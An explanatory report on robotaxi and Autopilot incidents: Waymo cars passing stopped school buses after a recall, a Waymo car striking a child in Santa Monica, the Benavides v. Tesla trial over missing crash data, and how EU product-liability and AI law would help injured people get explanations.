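In March the NTSB, which had investigated the Williston and Tempe crashes, published a detailed account of one incident after the repair, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, five of them driven by people.

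The priority-vehicle rule doesn't appear in this account. The car waited, as it was meant to after the update, until an employee gave it false information. But the employee's mistake is only part of the cause. Waymo would also have to explain why its software needed human help with a bus that had its lights flashing, what the employee could see, and why one wrong answer was enough to set the car moving. By mid-January Waymo and the district had collected data together on different light patterns, so the company may have suspected that its software had trouble recognising the signals.

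The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. It is also examining the other Austin incidents, including one on 25 March, when children were boarding (Talk 1370). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether a remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal, it also wants to determine what caused the incidents that occurred after the repair. The agency can then press for a new or wider recall, but opening the query does not mean it has found that the repair failed.

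The fact that most incidents came after 17 November 2025 does not show that they became more frequent. If there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before that date and 60 in the fifty weeks after it, most would have followed the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from more than four to about one. NHTSA keeps the real total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

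The count also differs from the one in Austin, where most of the known violations came before the repair. NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from that district, and the number of incidents from Waymo's own records is confidential. In its questions to Waymo, NHTSA defined the behaviour broadly enough to include passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm, so some of the later incidents may be milder than those in the Austin videos.

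Waymo's account of the cause implied that no incidents of this kind would happen after 17 November, so the company would still have to explain those that did, even if they were much less frequent.

### Wrong, incomplete or badly repaired

Incidents after a repair can mean that the company misunderstood the fault, that it found only one of several faults, or that it understood the fault but did not remove it. Engineers could tell these apart by replaying the incidents from autumn 2025 with the priority-vehicle rule switched off, and by checking the later incidents for signs that the same rule was involved.

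| Waymo's explanation was | Autumn incidents replayed without the rule | Incidents after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The car still drives on | The real cause, never identified, is still at work |
| Right but incomplete | The car waits in some and drives on in others | Other causes, such as a wrong answer from remote staff |
| Right, with a poor repair | The car waits | The rule still makes the car move off |

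The public evidence weakly suggests that Waymo's explanation is right but incomplete. The incident of 12 January had at least one cause that the explanation does not mention, and the violations before the new release probably did too. It seems less likely that the explanation is entirely wrong, because Waymo had the cars' data and software, noticed that incidents rose after the release, and says it validated the update before deploying it, though all of this comes from Waymo.

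Nobody has published the causes of the other later incidents. They may have happened because the repair was poor or because a later software release introduced a new fault.

An explanation can be accurate in every sentence and still be incomplete. The recall report describes a defect in particular software releases, and Waymo did not claim that this defect was the only reason its cars might pass a school bus. A parent in Austin who read that the company had found and fixed the problem could easily have thought it was.

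Before the January incident, NHTSA had asked for the evidence that would separate these possibilities. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, required Waymo to explain briefly the decision-making behind every potential violation and to supply video alongside the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users. If Waymo says that a car moved to make way for a bus, investigators can check whether the software predicted that the bus would need the space.

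The UN regulation apparently contains no general duty to explain individual decisions, but NHTSA could demand explanations under its ordinary power to investigate defects. NHTSA also asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance, the software version involved in each incident and the causes the company had identified. The answers were due on 20 January.

Waymo could have stopped driving near school buses while it looked for the remaining causes. In another case, which led to a June 2026 recall over driving around construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to its report to NHTSA. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, nine days after it started updating the cars. A similar restriction during school journeys would have covered much of the working day in Austin, but it would have protected children from failures whose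 causes nobody had yet found.

### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo has also defended its cars by saying that they now do better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses between August and early December, and School Bus Fleet reports that people committed the vast majority of such violations. Waymo's claim may be true, but testing it requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met, as well as how many violations each committed.

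Waymo made a more elaborate comparison after one of its cars, with no one inside, hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street towards an elementary school from behind a double-parked SUV. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child had minor injuries. A remote employee called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police came (Santa Monica Daily Press). Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and filed its compulsory crash report five days later.

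Waymo compared its car's speed at impact with the speed at which a modelled attentive human driver would have hit the child. To make such a comparison, engineers first use the car's data to establish its speed v and its distance d from the child's path when the child came into view. They then replace the software with a model driver who starts from the same place at the same speed, reacts after a time t and brakes with a deceleration a. If the driver brakes before reaching the child but can't stop in time, the speed at impact is

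v_impact = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

The numbers below are invented. The child appears 6 metres ahead, and every driver brakes at 7 m/s².

| Driver | Speed on approach | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30 km/h | 0.2 s | Hits the child at 11 km/h |
| Attentive person | 30 km/h | 0.6 s | Hits the child at 27 km/h |
| Faster person | 30 km/h | 0.4 s | Hits the child at 20 km/h |
| Attentive person who had slowed down | 20 km/h | 0.6 s | Stops half a metre short |

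The software does much better than the attentive person at the same speed, and the difference could determine how badly the child is hurt. But the size of its advantage depends on the reaction time that engineers assume for the human driver. Exponent, the consultancy that analysed the Cruise crash, allowed two to three seconds. With a reaction time that long, the person in this example would hit the child at 30 km/h without braking.

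The last row shows a greater weakness, which is that a comparison beginning when the child appears starts the model driver at whatever speed the car was already going. A careful person might have slowed down several seconds earlier because of the school, the crossing guard and the parked cars, or noticed feet moving under the SUV. The calculation also assumes that the child would have run the same way in front of a different driver, and that neither driver would have steered.

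The comparison can therefore show that the software braked well once it detected the child, but not why the car hit the child. The car's speed as it passed the parked SUV may be part of the reason. To explain that speed, Waymo would have to show whether its software registered the school, the children and the blocked view, and how each affected its plan. NHTSA is investigating how the car drove before it braked, including whether it was appropriately cautious so near a school at drop-off time and whether it kept to the speed limit.

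### What a fleet adds

Investigators have only one collision to study in Santa Monica, but they can compare the school-bus incidents to see what the cars had in common, such as the software version, the angle of approach, the pattern of the lights or a call to remote assistance. On its own, the 12 January incident could have been blamed on one employee's mistake. If a dozen others also involved a wrong answer from remote staff, the design of the question they were asked would be a likelier cause.

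A fleet operator can also compare two versions of its software on the same streets in the same week. Waymo updated its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, and Austin recorded five violations in that period. Suppose that updated cars accounted for half of all encounters with stopped buses during the rollout. If the update made no difference, the chance that all five violations involved cars with the old software would be ½ to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. That result would be good evidence that the update worked, whereas even one or two violations by updated cars would have given Waymo reason to doubt it before filing the recall report.

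A successful update would be weaker evidence that Waymo's explanation was right, because the update also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, any of which might have stopped the cars from driving on. To separate the effects, engineers could replay each recorded encounter with the software from before August, with the faulty release, and with the faulty release changed only in its priority-vehicle rule. If Waymo's account is correct, only the unaltered faulty release should make the car set off too early.

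School-bus incidents suit replay unusually well because many of the cars were standing still when the software decided to go, so the recorded pictures remain valid up to that decision. For the 12 January incident, engineers could change the remote employee's "No" to "Yes" and see whether the car waits. Waymo can run such tests without waiting for NHTSA or the NTSB, and Koopman argues that it should already know whether the behaviour is old or new.

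People outside the company mostly have to rely on counts, which mean little without the number of encounters with school buses. Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations for its behaviour around school buses since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. With that figure for the months before and after the update, NHTSA could calculate whether the cars had improved.

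## What an injured person can find out: the Benavides trial and European law

NHTSA can order a company to hand over its records, but someone injured by a car usually has to sue for them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a fatal crash in Florida, the claimants needed more than five years to get the car's data. The jury then held Tesla partly responsible, although nobody had explained how the car's software made decisions. In the European Union, a new product liability directive will make such data easier to get and, in some cases, let a claimant win because the maker has no explanation.

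### The missing crash data

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S, using Autopilot, the driver-assistance system involved in the Williston crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which had overridden Autopilot's limit of 72 km/h for that road and raised the speed to 100 km/h. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

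Moments later, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", data that the company can turn into a video of what the car detected and planned. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. When the claimants asked for the data in 2023, Tesla told them it had never received a complete snapshot.

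The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the claimants obtained them in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what data it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the claimants, objected that this could destroy the data. In October he searched a copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found key data from the crash and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

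The claimants accused Tesla of hiding evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case in their favour without a trial. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom called Tesla's failure to find the data negligent but found too little evidence that it was deliberate. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the claimants for the cost of obtaining and analysing the snapshot. She declined to decide the case in their favour, partly because they now had the data three months before the trial.

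The claimants had the data only because the police had kept the computers and a hacker could read them. An honest mistake by Tesla would have left the claimants just as badly informed as a cover-up. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

### What the car had detected

The table combines distances from the court record and from the video that greentheonly made. The times assume a constant 100 km/h.

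| Event | Distance away | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction | At least 305 m | 11 s |
| The radar detected the Tahoe, according to the claimants | Over 107 m | 3.9 s |
| The video shows that the car had detected a vehicle | 52 m | 1.9 s |
| Autopilot switched itself off | 46 m | 1.65 s |
| The video shows that the car had detected a pedestrian | 35 m | 1.3 s |

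According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. It gave no audible warning of any of these and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot showed a visual alert when it switched off, but the car gave no reason for the shutoff.

Each side thought the video helped its case. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The video is weak evidence of that, since 1.9 seconds gives a driver very little time to react. McGee's admission that he could have seen the junction from at least 305 metres away is much stronger evidence.

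The claimants argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. How much a warning would have helped depends on how early the car could have given it. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 43 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Automatic braking that began 52 metres from the Tahoe could just have prevented the crash, but a driver who was warned at that distance and took a second to react would still have hit it at about 65 km/h. If the radar did detect the Tahoe at 107 metres, a warning then would have given even a driver who was slow to react time to stop.

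### What the jury needed to understand

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury put the claimants' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

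In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) summarised the three design defects that the claimants had alleged:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel, which did not ensure that the driver was paying attention.
- The automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane.

These claims are about Tesla's design choices. The owner's manual and the road are enough to show that McGee used Autopilot where he shouldn't have. The car's log was the main evidence for the claim about attention. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, including once on the fatal drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that each lockout lasted only until he put the car in park and back into drive. One of the claimants' experts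 argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

The claim about braking came closest to addressing how the software worked internally, but the jury could consider what the system was designed to brake for without learning how it recognised a Tahoe. The claimants' engineering expert, Alan Moore, had not said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have come on. The claimants also did not have to establish why Autopilot switched itself off.

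Florida law also focuses on the product. A design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The defect must be a substantial cause of the injury but need not be the only one, so McGee's carelessness did not clear Tesla.

The jury also heard a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. To judge this claim, it needed an account of what users were told before and during the drive, which Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger call a second-order explanation in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that it would not brake while McGee was overriding its cruise control. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and the claimants blamed Tesla's marketing for such beliefs.

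A robotaxi case would have no driver like McGee, so the court might have to examine the driving decision itself more closely. Buiten and colleagues write that a claimant might then have to show, for example, that a sensor failed or that the system was poorly trained for the conditions. They add that courts may need failure rates for the whole fleet, and that a court can sometimes assign liability without knowing in detail what happened.

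It is hard to tell how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict, because the jury also heard at length about Tesla's failure to produce them. Tesla argues that the evidence of that failure was irrelevant and inflamed the jury. It cites an interview in which one of the claimants' experts attributed the punitive damages to a cover-up.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技, 2026) reports. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. There was no news of a ruling by early December.

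### Europe's recommendations and the AI Act

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to get explanations without a lawsuit like this one. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 recommendations, three of which matter most to an injured person. Under Recommendation 14, users would get explanations of the car's decisions in language they can follow, and investigators would be able to trace outcomes. Recommendation 18 is a "duty to explain" for the people and companies behind the car. They should be able to justify how it operates before a suitable body, and the system should not be too complex or opaque for them to do so. Recommendation 20 is for fair compensation, possibly without proof that anyone was at fault.

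None of this is binding. *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2022) lists explainability as one of three subjects on which engineers most urgently need more detailed guidance.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give clear information to the organisations that use the systems. But under Article 2(2), these duties do not apply directly to AI in motor vehicles and some other products that have their own approval regimes. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's main technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. This spares carmakers two overlapping assessments, but an injured pedestrian can't rely on a requirement until the Commission has put it into those rules.

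Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as refusing them a loan. The organisation must explain the role of the AI and the main elements of the decision. Annex III does not list a car's driving software. It does list safety components used in managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes them. Even without these limits, Article 2(2) would prevent the right from applying to vehicles.

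The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, do not appear to change this. They mainly postpone the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and until August 2028 for AI in products.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If a robotaxi stored recognisable pictures of the pedestrian it hit, she can ask for them without going to court. The company normally has a month to answer and can't charge for a first copy. It may have to obscure other people in the pictures, and it isn't required to create data it never stored.

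The GDPR also gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-check case that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a court or authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. However, it is doubtful that a failure to brake counts as such a decision about the pedestrian. She is therefore more likely to obtain the pictures under the GDPR than an explanation of why the car didn't brake.

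### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 is much more useful to her. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must write it into national law. If a country misses that deadline, a claimant generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. Cars already on the market by then stay under the old rules, although a software update that substantially modifies a car may bring it under the new ones.

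The directive counts software as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately. It also covers digital services that a product needs to work, which could include a robotaxi's live map. The maker remains responsible for updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update that the car needs to stay safe. Claimants can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property.

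A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but not that the maker was careless. The directive makes this easier to prove in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence and, if the cost is proportionate, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. According to the directive's preamble, the maker may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it already has. This does not oblige it to investigate why the car acted as it did.

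The second is a set of presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut. The court must presume a defect if any of these applies:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

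If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, Article 10(4) requires the claimant to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume the defect, the link or both. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She doesn't have to explain those workings to show that proof is excessively difficult.

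The word "likely" may help claimants more in some countries than in others. A German court normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so "likely" is a much lower standard there. In Ireland, a claimant normally has to show that something is more probable than not, so the word may change little.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi sold in 2027 hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing at night and breaks her leg. A shop's camera shows that she was in plain view when the car was 30 metres away. At 40 km/h, the car needed about 14 metres to stop, including a half-second delay, but it braked only over the last 5 metres and hit her at 26 km/h. The car runs a strict end-to-end model.

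1. **She chooses whom to sue.** The carmaker is the obvious defendant. If another company supplied faulty driving software, she can sue that company too, and each is liable to her for the whole loss.
2. **She makes the claim plausible.** The shop's video, the police report and her medical records should be enough.
3. **She asks for evidence.** Her lawyer requests the car's crash recording, the raw sensor data, the software version, the results of night-time tests and records of similar incidents. The court orders what is necessary and proportionate.
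4. **The maker responds.** If it withholds the sensor data, the court presumes that the car was defective. A collision with a pedestrian is typical of a car that brakes too late, so the court presumes the causal link as well.
5. **She deals with the gap that remains.** Suppose the maker discloses everything, but its engineers can't say why the model braked late. They suspect glare from an oncoming car. She argues that this was an obvious malfunction, but the court isn't sure and turns to Article 10(4). Her expert runs a separate detector on the recording, and it finds her at 28 metres. The maker's records show four similar late stops. The court decides that a defect is likely and presumes it.
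6. **The maker tries to rebut the presumption.** It could replay the scene without the glare and show that the car then stops in time, but this would only show that the glare mattered. It would also have to show that a safe car could not have been expected to cope with the glare, for example because a careful driver would have been dazzled too. If it can't, it pays.

The maker also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. This defence should fail here, even if a company argues that nobody can fully understand an end-to-end model, because more tests at night could have revealed the late braking without revealing its cause. Buiten and colleagues similarly warn against letting companies plead that "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know".

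The same rules would have changed the dispute in Florida. Judge Bloom found no bad faith, so she refused to treat the missing snapshot as grounds for deeming Autopilot defective. The directive doesn't mention bad faith as a condition for its presumption, so a negligent failure to disclose the data would apparently be enough. The presumption would also have been milder than the penalty the claimants wanted, because Tesla could still have tried to rebut it.

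The division of fault would also have mattered less. Under the directive, the carelessness of a third party such as McGee does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. The claimants could have sought all their compensation from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it would not have allowed the $200 million in punitive damages.

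### An explanation, or the cost of not having one

A right to an explanation would get the woman an answer from the company, such as "The camera was dazzled by glare", but she couldn't easily tell whether that was the real cause. The directive gives her no such right, but it puts the maker at a disadvantage if it can't explain the crash, and her expert can challenge any explanation it offers. Makers can choose how to prepare, for instance by storing more sensor data, keeping old software versions or building a modular system. A company with a strict end-to-end model can still sell it, but has to allow for the claims it may lose because it can't explain a crash. This seems fairer than leaving the injured person to bear that cost, since she had no say in the design.

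Buiten and colleagues suggest going further and letting courts consider whether a more explainable design was feasible when they decide whether a product is defective. That could be a mistake if the more explainable car were also more dangerous. The directive's presumptions avoid this problem because they concern proof and do not make opacity itself a defect.

Liability, however, is a weak way to find faults. It works only after someone has been hurt and has sued, and compensation doesn't repair the car. Suppose a maker loses 20 such claims a year at €100,000 each, and software whose decisions its engineers could trace would cost €10 million a year. The maker would save €8 million a year by paying the claims and leaving the causes unknown. Settlements can also keep the cause secret. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon said that Tesla had offered them a confidential settlement, which they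 refused because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Regulators therefore still need their own power to make manufacturers identify the cause of a crash and fix it.

### Trade secrets and the cost of experts

Carmakers object that disclosure could expose their most valuable software to competitors. Under the directive, courts must consider trade secrets and can protect confidential material, for example by limiting who can see it or closing part of a hearing to the public. In the robotaxi case, the court might let one independent expert watch a replay at the company's offices. An expert who understands the software may still go on to work for a competitor, but as in the Cruise case, that risk is no reason to withhold plain facts about what the car did.

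The cost of experts is a more serious problem, and the directive only partly solves it. The woman doesn't have to explain the model, but she still needs someone to analyse the recording and show that a defect is likely. If her losses are €60,000 and the analysis costs €40,000, suing makes little sense unless she is fairly sure of recovering that cost. The claimants in Florida could attract lawyers and pay for experts because they might win many millions. European awards are usually far smaller, and the losing side often has to pay some of the winner's costs.

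She may never need to sue the maker. Buiten and colleagues note that several countries hold users of motor vehicles strictly liable for the harm the vehicles cause. There, she would have to prove only her injury and that the vehicle caused it. The vehicle's compulsory insurance would normally pay. The insurer, which can afford experts and compare claims from many crashes, could then pursue the maker under the directive. She would be compensated sooner, but the insurer might settle with the maker without anyone telling her why the car failed to stop.
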